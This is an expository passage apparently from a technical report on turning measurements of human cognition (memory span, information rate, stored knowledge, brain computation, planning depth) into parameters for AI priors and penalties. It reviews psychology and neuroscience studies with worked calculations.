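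Testing a third reward narrows the range. If the person is right 76% of the time for two dollars, going from 70% to 76% costs between 6 and 12 cents, and going from 76% to 80% costs between 8 and 16, for a total between 14 and 28 cents. An experimenter who raised the reward in small enough increments could trace the cost of accuracy from 70% to 80%. This would measure the cost, but it would not identify which mental operations the person used, and the result would not extend to accuracies or tasks outside the experiment.

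Many models go further and assume a particular shape for the cost, most often a fixed cost per bit of information. This leads to the same formula as the KL penalty in the previous section, with a single $\beta$. In this example, 70% accuracy for a dollar gives a $\beta$ of about 0.85 per dollar. The formula then predicts 84% accuracy for two dollars and 97% for four, far above the 76% and 80% in the example. Choices can therefore pass the general test without fitting any single $\beta$.

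Dean and Nathaniel Neligh found a conflict of this kind in experiments published in 2023. People adjusted their attention to the rewards as the general theory predicts, but the cost per bit of information did not fit their behaviour. A $\beta$ measured at one level of reward may therefore be wrong at another level in the same task, so it is a poor choice for an AI that will face very different stakes.

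Even the general test requires the experimenter to know what a correct answer is worth to the person. If someone values being right at an extra dollar for its own sake, as some of the bus forecasters may have, the first range in the example moves from 10–40 cents to 20–50 cents, even though the choices are the same. The uncertainty is far greater when the experimenter does not know the person's goals at all.

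## Measurements of memory, information rate and computing power

Capacity experiments avoid part of this problem by asking people to do as much as they can. An experimenter who reads out longer and longer lists of digits doesn't need to know how much the listener values remembering a digit, as long as the listener is trying. Other researchers have added up how much a person learns in a lifetime, or estimated what the brain's cells could store and compute. Many of the results are in bits or operations per second, but most of these still can't be put directly into a prior.

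### How many things people hold in mind

The most famous figure comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). People asked to identify a tone from a set begin to confuse the tones once there are more than about six, and their answers never carry much more than 2.5 bits of information. Miller concluded that immediate memory, by contrast, holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, his word for familiar units, however much information each one carries. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry nine bits in total, but they could also repeat about five words drawn from a set of a thousand, which carry about fifty.

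Miller also described how the psychologist Sidney Smith extended his memory span for binary digits by renaming groups of them, so that 101 became 5. Smith could hold about 12 of the new digits, so renaming in pairs gave a span of 24 binary digits and renaming in threes gave 36. Groups of four or five brought the span to about 40.

The estimate of seven chunks is probably too high, because people rehearse a list under their breath and group its items as they go. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that made both difficult, for example by having people repeat an irrelevant word aloud or by ending a list without warning. People typically remembered about four chunks, with most averages between three and five.

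In one common method, the experimenter shows $N$ coloured squares for a fraction of a second, waits briefly, then shows one of them again and asks whether its colour has changed. Suppose the person has stored $K$ of the colours, is always right about those, and otherwise guesses "changed" with probability $g$. The probabilities of reporting a real change ($H$) and of reporting one that did not happen ($F$) are then

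$$H = \frac{K}{N} + \Big(1-\frac{K}{N}\Big)g, \qquad F = \Big(1-\frac{K}{N}\Big)g.$$

Subtracting the false-alarm rate $F$ from the hit rate $H$ corrects for guessing and gives an estimate of the number of items held in memory, $K = N(H-F)$, where $N$ is the number of items shown. Someone who catches 70% of the changes among eight squares, and reports a change in 20% of the trials without one, has a $K$ of four.

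### Slots or a shared resource

This formula assumes that people store a colour perfectly or not at all. In *Discrete Fixed-Resolution Representations in Visual Working Memory* (2008), Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck tested something close to that assumption by asking people to pick the remembered colour on a colour wheel. Some answers clustered around the right colour, and others fell anywhere on the wheel, like guesses. Showing people six coloured squares instead of three produced many more guesses but hardly widened the cluster. Zhang and Luck concluded that people have about three memory slots of fixed precision, and that they remember nothing about a colour that doesn't get a slot.

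Paul Bays and Masud Husain reached a different conclusion in the same year, in *Dynamic Shifts of Limited Working Memory Resources in Human Vision*. In their experiments, precision fell steadily from the first item onwards, with no break at three or four. People also remembered an item more precisely when they were about to look at it, at the expense of the other items. This suggests that working memory is a resource people can divide as they like. In later resource models, precision varies at random from one item to the next, which produces some answers so poor that they look like guesses. It is therefore hard to distinguish the two theories by the shape of the errors.

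A designer who took this literally would build different machines for the two theories. One would have three or four registers of fixed size, and the other would have any number of entries sharing a limited amount of precision. In the second machine, the total number of bits would depend on how the precision is divided as well as on how much there is. If a person's errors on the 360-degree wheel have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ degrees, an answer carries about $\log_2(360/(4.13\sigma))$ bits, which is 2.6 bits for one colour at 14 degrees. If the person divides the same precision equally among four colours, the variance quadruples and $\sigma$ doubles to 28 degrees. Each answer then carries 1.6 bits, but the four together carry about 6.5.

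### Why a chunk has no fixed size

People also compress what they hold in visual working memory. In *Compression in Visual Working Memory* (2009), Timothy Brady, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez showed people eight colours at a time, arranged in pairs. Participants who usually saw certain colours paired together came to remember about five colours, while those who saw random pairs stayed at about three. The advantage disappeared once the pairs became random for everyone. A model with a constant capacity in bits fitted these results if it gave frequent pairs shorter codes than rare ones.

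Memory may therefore have a limit in bits, but the limit applies to information after it has been compressed, and the participants compressed it with a code they had only just learned. Brady and colleagues could calculate that code because they had chosen how often each pair appeared, but nobody has that information about the codes a person builds up over a lifetime.

Samuel Planton and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Memory for Binary Sequences*, proposed a code with instructions for staying on the same item, switching to the other one and repeating a block, including repeats inside repeats. A sequence such as AABBAABBAABBAABB therefore has a short formula despite its 16 items. Participants heard or saw a sequence repeatedly and tried to notice when an item was wrong. They did worse on sequences whose shortest formula was longer, and formula length predicted their performance better than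 six rival measures did. Formula length improved the fit even when the statistical model included how often each item followed each other item. This is good evidence that people compress binary sequences in a way like this. It does not determine how many bits an instruction occupies in memory, since the researchers fitted the weights of the instructions to the data.

Expertise changes the size of a chunk much more. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites work by William Chase and Herbert Simon, who gave chess players five seconds to look at a position. A master could put back about 16 pieces from memory and a beginner about four, but the master's advantage largely vanished when the pieces were placed at random. In a 1980 study, K. Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon trained a student who began with a span of seven digits. The student, a runner,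 learned to treat groups of digits as race times. After more than 200 hours of practice, the student could repeat 79 digits, about 262 bits, but still only about six letters.

The student presumably held in mind a few pointers to things already in long-term memory. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, similarly describe words as index entries in a codebook that speaker and listener share. They cite an estimate that a 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 dictionary words. If these are equally likely, picking one takes about 15 bits, so four words take about 61 bits, compared with four bits for four binary digits.

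A span of four chunks therefore does not determine how much memory a machine should have. Four one-bit registers and four links to encyclopaedia articles would both satisfy it. Researchers who build memory limits into language models have to choose the size of each entry themselves.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits per second. The paper calculates the rate for a task from the number of different actions a person could have performed in the time, counting only differences that matter to the task. For example, an expert typist copying English makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count as a different action because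 it doesn't change the text.

| Task | What they counted | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits recalled after five minutes of study | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for whichever lamp lights up | A choice among two to ten lamps | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris | Three or four placements a second, 36 options each | About 7 |
| Typing English | Ten characters a second | 10 |
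| Moving the arm quickly between targets | Movements accurate enough to hit the target | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of $2^{65}$ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Following an English presentation | 160 words a minute | About 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | One of $2^{226}$ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second | 28–45 |
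| Speaking, in 17 languages | Speech rate times information per syllable | 39 |
| Recognising line drawings | About two of 1,000 possible objects in half a second | 30–50 |

The highest rates are about ten times the lowest, but that difference hardly matters to Zheng and Meister, who want to explain why behaviour is so much slower than the senses. A human eye has about six million cones, the cells used for daylight vision, and each can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. That is roughly 100 million times the 10 bits per second estimated for behaviour. The sensory figure is a capacity under ideal conditions, however, and it depends on where in the eye the bits are counted. Zheng and Meister get at most 100 million bits per second for the million fibres of the optic nerve. Xie and Alanwar report a lower estimate of about ten million, scaled up from recordings in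 guinea pigs.

The more serious problem for anyone who wants a parameter is that the behavioural figures depend on a probability model. If the typist were equally likely to press any of 32 keys, each keystroke would carry five bits and the rate would be 50 bits per second. Zheng and Meister have a good reason for not counting this way, since typists slow down sharply when copying random letters. But they do not apply the same correction everywhere, and they acknowledge that the figure of 39 bits per second for speech still includes much of the redundancy of language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), which compares human speech with animal communication, cites that figure for speech sounds and an estimate of about 13 bits per second for words.

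Processing a bit doesn't seem to take a constant amount of mental work either. In the lamp experiments, people gained about five bits per second, or about 200 milliseconds per extra bit. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people responded to a sequence of stimuli, and each extra bit of surprise added only 32 milliseconds to their reaction times. Their reaction times also varied systematically when every step in the sequence carried the same amount of information. The arrangement of possible steps made some easier to anticipate than others.

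### The dispute over what counts

Most criticism of the 10-bit figure concerns movement. Britton Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski replied to it in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025). According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times in 2024 that the estimate left out standing and walking, while accepting it for conscious tasks. Matt Angle, who runs the brain-implant company Paradromics, estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that merely describing a person's basic posture takes about 465 bits per second. Paradromics has a commercial interest in the brain needing a fast connection.

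Zheng and Meister's definition deliberately excludes most of this. They point out that the entropy of behaviour has no natural value without a task, because it grows with the precision of the measurement. Recording a moving toe in microns yields more bits than recording it in centimetres. This is a fair answer to Angle, whose figure would change with the precision used to describe each joint. It answers Sauerbrei and Pruszynski less well, because staying upright on a rocking boat is also a task, and anyone who doesn't make the right small corrections falls over.

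The paper also considers the objection that people learn a great deal without noticing. Its main example is an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, the kittens learned only that lines fall within a 40-degree range rather than 180, which amounts to $\log_2(180/40)$, or about two bits. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister rejects a different objection, that slow fingers hold the typist back, because perception without much movement, as in inspecting the cube, runs at about the same rate.

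*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn. The fingers, spinal cord and cerebellum work out the grip and timing, with help from the mechanics of the cube. The 10-bit rate measures the decisions, not their execution. Jiang adds that people might still have a faster internal stream of plans that never shows in their behaviour, and that its size is an empirical question.

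This reading seems right, and it limits what the figure can be used for. A chess player who thinks for a minute and picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about five bits, or 0.08 bits per second, but may have been thinking as hard as any typist. Throughput measures the information in a person's choices, and a choice that carries only a few bits can take an enormous amount of computation.

### How much people know

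Thomas Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) drew on experiments to estimate how much information people retain. Participants read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and later took tests sensitive enough to detect partial memories. The results suggested that people retain roughly one or two bits per second, which came to about $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime after allowing for forgetting. Other methods in the paper, including one based on how much knowledge people need to perform as they do, gave figures of similar size.

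Landauer called this the functional information content of memory. Someone who picks out which of two photographs they saw last week needs to have remembered only enough to tell them apart. The estimate therefore covers only what the tests could detect, and a person may store much more that no test has measured. A rougher calculation in *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* gives a larger answer, about $10^{10}$ bits. It starts from the guess that an average person knows about as much as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains, which fits on two CDs when compressed. This assumes that the everyday things people know happen to balance the encyclopaedia entries they don't.

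Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi (2019) built up an estimate for one kind of knowledge, in *Humans Store About 1.5 Megabytes of Information During Language Acquisition*. They added the bits needed for each part of English:

| Part of the language | Best estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| The sounds | 750 |
| The sound of each word | 400,000 |
| The meaning of each word | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
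| Grammar | 700 |

Word meanings make up nearly all of the 12.5 million bits. To estimate them, Mollica and Piantadosi treated meanings as positions in a space with many dimensions and asked how much learning a word narrows down its position. The answer depends on the number of dimensions and the precision required, so their totals range from about 0.8 million to 41 million bits. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, the best estimate is about 300 bits per meaning. At that rate, the four words from the earlier example, which take 61 bits to select from a vocabulary, have meanings that total about 1,200 bits.

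Both estimates are more useful to a designer than a span of four chunks because they express knowledge in bits. But each assumes an efficient code chosen by the researcher, and nobody knows how many bits the brain uses to store a word such as "dog".

### What the genome and the brain allow

A different approach is to estimate the most information a person could have received. Zheng and Meister start with the genome, which has about three billion bases. Each base is one of four types, so it holds two bits, and the total is $6\times10^9$ bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. This is a generous upper bound on what people inherit, because most of the genome doesn't encode genes and people differ at only a small fraction of it.

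The genome bound is an upper limit on the length of the prior that evolution gave us, but only relative to a reference machine, in the sense used for Kolmogorov complexity. Here the reference machine is biochemistry, because a genome needs a living cell to read it and a body to grow in. A computer program that produced the same newborn mind might need a long interpreter for that chemistry in addition to the genome. It might also be far shorter than the genome, since it could omit the instructions for building organs such as the liver.

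Zheng and Meister estimate how much information a person could acquire in a lifetime by assuming a rate of 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years. The total is about $3\times10^{10}$ bits, less than four gigabytes. This is an upper bound only if no information enters the brain by a faster route, and some of their critics dispute that assumption.

Estimates based on the brain's physical storage are far less consistent. Zheng and Meister multiply $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, by about five bits each and get roughly 50 terabytes. *Evolution of the human brain* cites a capacity of 1.25 terabytes. The calculation behind the encyclopaedia comparison puts raw storage at between one and ten gigabytes. The largest and smallest figures differ by a factor of about 50,000. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, questions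 whether synapses are the right thing to count. Every two weeks, the hippocampus, a region important for memory, replaces most of the small outgrowths that mark its synaptic connections, yet memories can last a lifetime. Cook suggests that the machinery that copies genes into RNA stores memories. Cook acknowledges that this is speculative, but the objection to counting synapses doesn't depend on it.

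Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, surveyed estimates of the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One method multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which signals reach them and the number of operations needed to imitate each signal, then adds an allowance for other processes in the cells. This gives between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations per second would be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ at less than 10%.

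Older figures fall in a similar range. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* cites Ralph Merkle's estimate of $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ logical operations per second. *Artificial Stupidity* mentions the equivalent of $10^{14}$ instructions per second, based on what a robot needs to detect edges in an image, and an upper estimate of about $10^{17}$ operations from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The rough agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because a logical operation, an instruction and a multiplication are different units, and several of the estimates start from the same counts of neurons and synapses.

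### Converting the figures into parameters

| Figure | Size | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cowan's span | About four chunks | Behaviour: what people can report shortly afterwards |
| Zheng and Meister's rate | About 10 bits per second | Behaviour: choices that affect a task |
| Landauer's estimate | About $10^9$ bits | Storage, inferred from performance on tests |
| Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate | About $1.25\times10^7$ bits | Storage that knowing English would require |
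| The genome | At most $6\times10^9$ bits | Hardware: inherited instructions for building a body |
| The synapses | About $5\times10^{14}$ bits | Hardware: settings the brain could have |
| Carlsmith's main range | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second | Hardware: computing needed to imitate the brain's cells |

Confusing one kind of figure with another produces large errors. If the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and behaviour carries 10 bits per second, the brain performs $10^{14}$ operations for each bit of behaviour. Using the typist's rate to limit an AI's computation would therefore set the limit 14 orders of magnitude below the brain's. Estimating how much a person believes from the synapses would give a figure half a million times Landauer's.

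Measurements of behaviour and storage differ less, but still by a factor of ten. At 10 bits per second, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day handles about $10^{10}$ bits in 50 years, while Landauer estimated that people remember about $10^9$. The two figures are compatible because people don't remember everything they process. A typist can copy a page perfectly and recall almost none of it an hour later.

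The epistemic state prior needs this kind of number because it describes an AI's user by the size of their beliefs and how fast these change. Landauer's $10^9$ bits is the natural candidate for the size. If a designer centres a bell curve on that estimate, with a standard deviation of 10% of it, and the true figure is $10^{10}$, the truth lies 90 standard deviations away and the prior penalises the correct description of the user by about 5,800 bits. The designer could instead spread the curve over orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of one factor of ten. The prior would then penalise the correct description by only 0.7 bits, but it would also penalise a description with a thousandth of the expected beliefs by only 6.5 bits. The measurements justify a curve about that wide, which penalises wrong descriptions of the user only weakly.

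No available measurement is a good estimate of how fast beliefs change. Landauer's one or two bits per second covers only information remembered long enough to be tested later, and Zheng and Meister's ten covers only information that affects the task at hand. A driver's beliefs about the positions of the surrounding cars change constantly, but most of those changes lead to no action and leave no memory, so neither figure includes them.

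A stored-knowledge estimate could also help set $\alpha$ for Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator, which must be smaller than the prior weight of the person's actual policy. If describing how the person acts takes $10^9$ bits, that weight is $2^{-10^9}$, and the imitator can discard a simple but mistaken model only after about a billion bits of evidence against it. At 10 bits of evidence per second, this would take nearly five years of 16-hour days. With Mollica and Piantadosi's figure for language alone, it would take about three weeks. A designer would do much better to start from a prior already trained on many people. Describing one more person under that prior takes far fewer bits, though none of the capacity measurements estimates how many.

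Using 10 bits per second as the permitted distance from a reference policy as well would be a bad mistake, even though KL divergence is also measured in bits. Suppose the reference policy types ordinary English as a person would. An AI that always types one particular ordinary text diverges from this policy by about one bit per character, the same amount by which the text would surprise a reader. An allowance of 10 bits per second would therefore let the AI type any ordinary English text at a typist's full speed.

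Computing power fits naturally into Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of running time to a hypothesis's length. Penalizing a hypothesis for human thinking time requires converting seconds into steps. On Carlsmith's range, a second of thought adds between 43 and 56 bits. The difference of about 13 bits changes the prior weight by a factor of 10,000. The speed prior penalizes time less relative to length, which halves the difference in bits and reduces the factor to 100.

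This uncertainty often cancels out. If one explanation takes a person ten seconds to work through and another takes 1,000, Levin's penalty is 6.6 bits larger for the second, however many operations the brain performs per second. The 13 bits of uncertainty matter when a designer compares a hypothesis timed in people with one timed on a computer, or wants an absolute limit on computation.

Even then, most of the brain's operations in any second go to seeing, breathing and sitting upright rather than to thinking about the hypothesis. Someone doing long division on paper completes perhaps one step a second. Counting only that step adds nothing to the penalty for a second of thought, while counting everything the neurons do adds at least 43 bits. The choice between these two ways of counting affects the penalty far more than Carlsmith's uncertainty does, and measuring the brain's hardware more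 precisely would not settle it.

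## Experiments on how far ahead people plan

Planning experiments estimate how many future steps a person considers before acting. Many game-playing programs already have a setting for this number, called the search depth, so it seems the easiest human limit to impose on a machine. To estimate it, researchers write a search algorithm with an adjustable depth, find the depth at which its choices best match a person's, and report that as the person's depth. The estimate therefore depends on the rest of the algorithm, especially how it scores the positions where the search stops.

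### One move with two explanations

Suppose a chess player can capture a pawn, but doing so would leave one of the player's knights with no safe square. The opponent would then attack the knight, and the player would have no way to save it. The player leaves the pawn alone and makes a quiet move.

One experimenter assumes that the player only counts pieces, with a pawn worth one point and a knight worth three. The capture scores +1 immediately and stays there through the opponent's attack and the player's next move. The score drops to −2 at the fourth step, when the player loses the knight. The quiet move scores 0 throughout. The experimenter concludes that the player looked at least four steps ahead.

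A second experimenter assumes that the player also subtracts two points for a knight with no safe square. The capture then scores −1 as soon as the player makes it, so a depth of one explains the same decision.

A different position could separate the two accounts. If the player could rescue the knight by giving check, a player who counts pieces four steps ahead would take the pawn, while the one-step player would still refuse it. But the second experimenter could explain taking the pawn too, by adding a rule about checks to the one-step player's evaluation. With a perfect evaluation, a player could find the best move in every position by looking one step ahead. An experimenter can therefore infer depth from choices only by assuming an evaluation, much as a hypothesis has a length only relative to a reference machine.

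### Four in a row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to estimate together how people evaluate positions and how far ahead they plan. It uses a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about $1.2\times10^{16}$ unfinished positions, far too many to memorise, but a player can score them fairly well using a few simple patterns.

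For the player about to move, the model's score for a position is roughly

$$V = w_c\,(\text{centre}) + \sum_i w_i\,(C\,n_i^{\text{own}} - n_i^{\text{opp}}) + \varepsilon.$$

The first term rewards pieces near the centre. Each $n_i$ counts one of four patterns: two pieces together, two with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. The weight $w_i$ sets how much that pattern matters, $C$ adjusts for whose turn it is, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

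The algorithm scores the position after every legal move and prunes, or discards, any move that scores worse than the best one by more than a threshold. It then goes to the end of the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, scores every legal move there, and revises the earlier scores, assuming each player picks the move that is best for them. After each round it stops with a fixed probability. To imitate human oversights, the algorithm randomly chooses some patterns to ignore before it starts, and it occasionally plays a random move.

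The model has ten adjustable parameters for each person, which do not include depth. To estimate depth, Van Opheusden and colleagues run the fitted model on 5,482 fixed positions and average the length of the best line when the search stops. The stopping probability largely determines this average. A depth of five means three of the player's own moves and two replies by the opponent.

In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves it hadn't been fitted to. Thirty observers who tried to tell its games from human ones were right only 55% of the time. The model also predicted how long people thought (a correlation of 0.35) and which empty squares they looked at (0.54). The eye movements matter because they give evidence of search that doesn't come from the choices. People tended to look at squares in the model's best line, even up to seven moves deep. A player who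 relied on a very good one-step evaluation would have little reason to look at those squares.

### Practice and time pressure

Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, from roughly five to six, although they were playing faster. They gained 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns. The quality of their evaluation fell slightly. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth rose by about one step per hundred games, but their evaluation, which was worse than the first group's at the start, also improved.

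Psychologists have long argued about whether experts succeed through pattern recognition or search. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, treat the experiment as a contribution to that debate. The two abilities may be hard to separate. When van Opheusden and colleagues asked people to rebuild positions from memory, experienced players were better at restoring the patterns that matter in the game. In one position, 84% of them correctly rebuilt a row of three, compared with 42% of novices. The researchers suggest that better pattern recognition lets a player evaluate more positions per second, leaving time to search deeper.

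Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their planning depth rose by about 0.04 steps for each extra second, or 0.6 steps between the shortest limit and the longest. But they didn't play any better. In the model, this is because they overlooked more patterns when they had more time. This makes it harder to infer how burdensome thinking is from its benefits, since the extra search here didn't improve play.

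These changes in depth are better established than the depth itself. The estimates of four to six steps are higher than players report or earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that noise accumulates along each line of play, so the later moves in a plan are only loosely planned. The random stopping rule also keeps the algorithm searching long after its choice of move has stopped changing. A rule that stops once further search is unlikely to change the move gives a lower depth, but its threshold can't be estimated from players' choices. Depth increased with expertise at every threshold in a wide range, and it correlated with playing strength in all 22 versions of the model that allowed the test. Practised players almost certainly search deeper than beginners, but nobody knows how many steps ahead either group searches.

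### People who have just learned the rules

People make most decisions outside a laboratory without having practised them for five hours. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) examines how people approach 121 games they have never played. A model that looks one step ahead fitted their moves slightly better than one that looks three steps ahead, and the three-step model often did better than a model of expert play. The difference between the one-step and three-step models mostly disappeared near the end of a game.

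The expert model came from the four-in-a-row research. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* explains that the model runs 636 rounds of search before each move, the average estimated from van Opheusden and colleagues' data, and reaches a depth of about five. Each round scores every legal move, and a half-full board has 18, so the algorithm scores more than 11,000 positions per move. A person who took ten seconds would have to score over a thousand positions a second. Nobody does this one position at a time, so 636 rounds is better understood as the setting that makes this algorithm choose moves as people do. Under Levin's penalty for running time, 636 rounds add 9.3 bits and 11,000 positions add 13.5, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either count.

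Researchers have since applied the same game to language models. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that the models' written reasoning is considerably shallower than the human estimate of four to six. The comparison is loose because the human estimate is based on people's choices rather than on written reasoning.

### Stopping at a large loss

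Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people look further down some branches than others, which a single depth also leaves out. Forty-six people planned sequences of two to eight moves between six boxes on a screen, pressing one of two keys for each move. Each move gained 140 or 20 points, or lost 20 points or a larger amount, which was 70, 100 or 140 depending on the group.

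Suppose one sequence loses 70 points and then gains 140, for a total of 70. A person who stops searching half the time when they meet a large loss values the sequence at $-70 + 0.5\times140 = 0$, and will prefer another that gains only 20. Someone who searches to the end but feels losses twice as strongly as gains also values it at zero. A sequence that ends with the loss distinguishes these two people, because there is nothing after the loss to ignore. The first person still counts the loss as 70 points, while the second counts it as 140.

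Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models that included both loss aversion and pruning. People treated a large loss as about 1.4 times as bad as an equal gain was good, but pruning improved the fit even after the model allowed for this. A model that assumed a complete search predicted 77% of choices, and the best model predicted 91%. In 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability of stopping the search was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

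People pruned about as much when it harmed their results as when it didn't, which suggests that pruning is a reflex rather than a sensible way to save effort. In the group whose large loss was 140, an equally good route always avoided the loss, so ignoring what lay beyond it did no harm. In the group whose large loss was 70, ignoring the gains beyond it did a lot of harm. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* replicated the basic result but found no difference between depressed and healthy people, although the original experiment had linked stronger pruning to mild depressive symptoms.

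An AI would need to model this reflex to predict people, but if it used the reflex in its own reasoning, it might reject a useful operation because the first week of recovery is painful.

### Planning a little, then relying on habit

When people stop searching, they still need some estimate of what comes next. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that they use habit, meaning the average result of similar choices in the past. Someone who plans $k$ steps values an action at

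$$Q = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}r_{k-1} + \gamma^k Q_{\text{habit}},$$

where each $r$ is a reward the person foresees, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $Q_{\text{habit}}$ is the remembered value of the place where planning stops.

In the experiment, people made two choices in a row and then found out whether they had reached a hidden point. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time and to another one otherwise. The point stayed in the same final place for about five trials before moving. After finding it, a person had to decide whether to begin the next trial with the same choice, and the answer reveals the depth of planning:

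| What happened on the winning trial | Plans two steps | Plans one step, then uses habit | Uses habit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual destination both times | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, then unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, then usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual both times | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

This measurement is cleaner than the one from the four-in-a-row game, because different planning depths predict different choices and positions are much simpler to score. Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice and 15 had 0.7 seconds. For both groups, the best model mixed two-step planning with one-step planning followed by habit. The group with less time relied more on habit. An average depth of 1.5 in such a task would describe a person who sometimes plans one step and sometimes two.

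A later theory in the same tradition, *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, predicts that experience should make planning shallower, because habits become accurate enough to trust. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that experience made planning deeper. Both could be right, since habits help when the same situation recurs, as on a daily commute, but few positions in four in a row do.

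### Watching people inspect their options

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by hiding the information and recording which pieces a person uncovers, and in what order. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies* uses this approach, which is called process tracing.

In one experiment of this kind, 95 people guided a cartoon spider through a web. Each spot on the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a spot revealed its value but took three seconds, and people could click as often as they liked before choosing a route of three moves. The web had only eight routes, but more than 2.7 billion possible orders of clicking.

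People clicked on a spot along the most promising route 82% of the time, compared with 52% for random clicking. Their average score was less than a point below the best possible for the number of clicks they made. In other versions, people checked the first step of each route when the largest gains and losses were all near the start, and followed one route to its end when they were all at the end. When people could click anywhere and the end mattered most, many began at the end and worked backwards.

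None of these strategies has an obvious planning depth. For example, a person who checks only the last spot on each route has looked three steps ahead but skipped the first two. The clicks also show strategies that require less memory than usual, because the values stay on the screen. The experimenter also chose the three-second delay that discourages clicking.

### Depth as a choice

Other experiments suggest that people plan about as far as a problem requires. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compares people's first attempts at gem-collecting puzzles with algorithms that plan one to eight steps ahead. In each of the eight groups of puzzles, the best match for most problems was the shallowest algorithm that could solve them. An experiment using only the easy puzzles would therefore have suggested a human limit of one or two steps.

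People also plan less than they can. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* reports that older adults planned fewer steps ahead than younger ones, but both groups planned further when the task was longer. Most people looked at least two steps ahead in three-step problems but fewer than two in two-step problems. Since they could plan two steps ahead in the longer problems, inability doesn't explain why they planned less in the shorter ones.

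When a task moves quickly, people trade off how far ahead they plan against how often they revise their plans. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, participants touched discs scrolling down a screen, and larger discs scored more. Those who looked further ahead revised their plans less often, and people looked further when the task was easier. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* finds that players think longer in positions where further thought is more valuable. Unlike a digit-span test, which measures a person's maximum, most planning experiments measure how much effort the person thought the problem deserved.

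### Reasoning about what other people will do

Economists count a different kind of step, in which people reason about what others will choose. Suppose everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 chooses 22, and continuing this reasoning forever leads to zero.

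Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume that players at step 0 choose at random. A player at step $k$ makes the best reply to a mixture of players at all the lower steps. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution, which *General Social Agents* (2025) writes as

$$f(k) = \frac{\tau^k e^{-\tau}}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 fits the data from many games. On that figure, 22% of players choose at random, 33% take one step, 25% take two and 19% take more. In the two-thirds game, players who take two steps pick 27 and those who take three pick 24.

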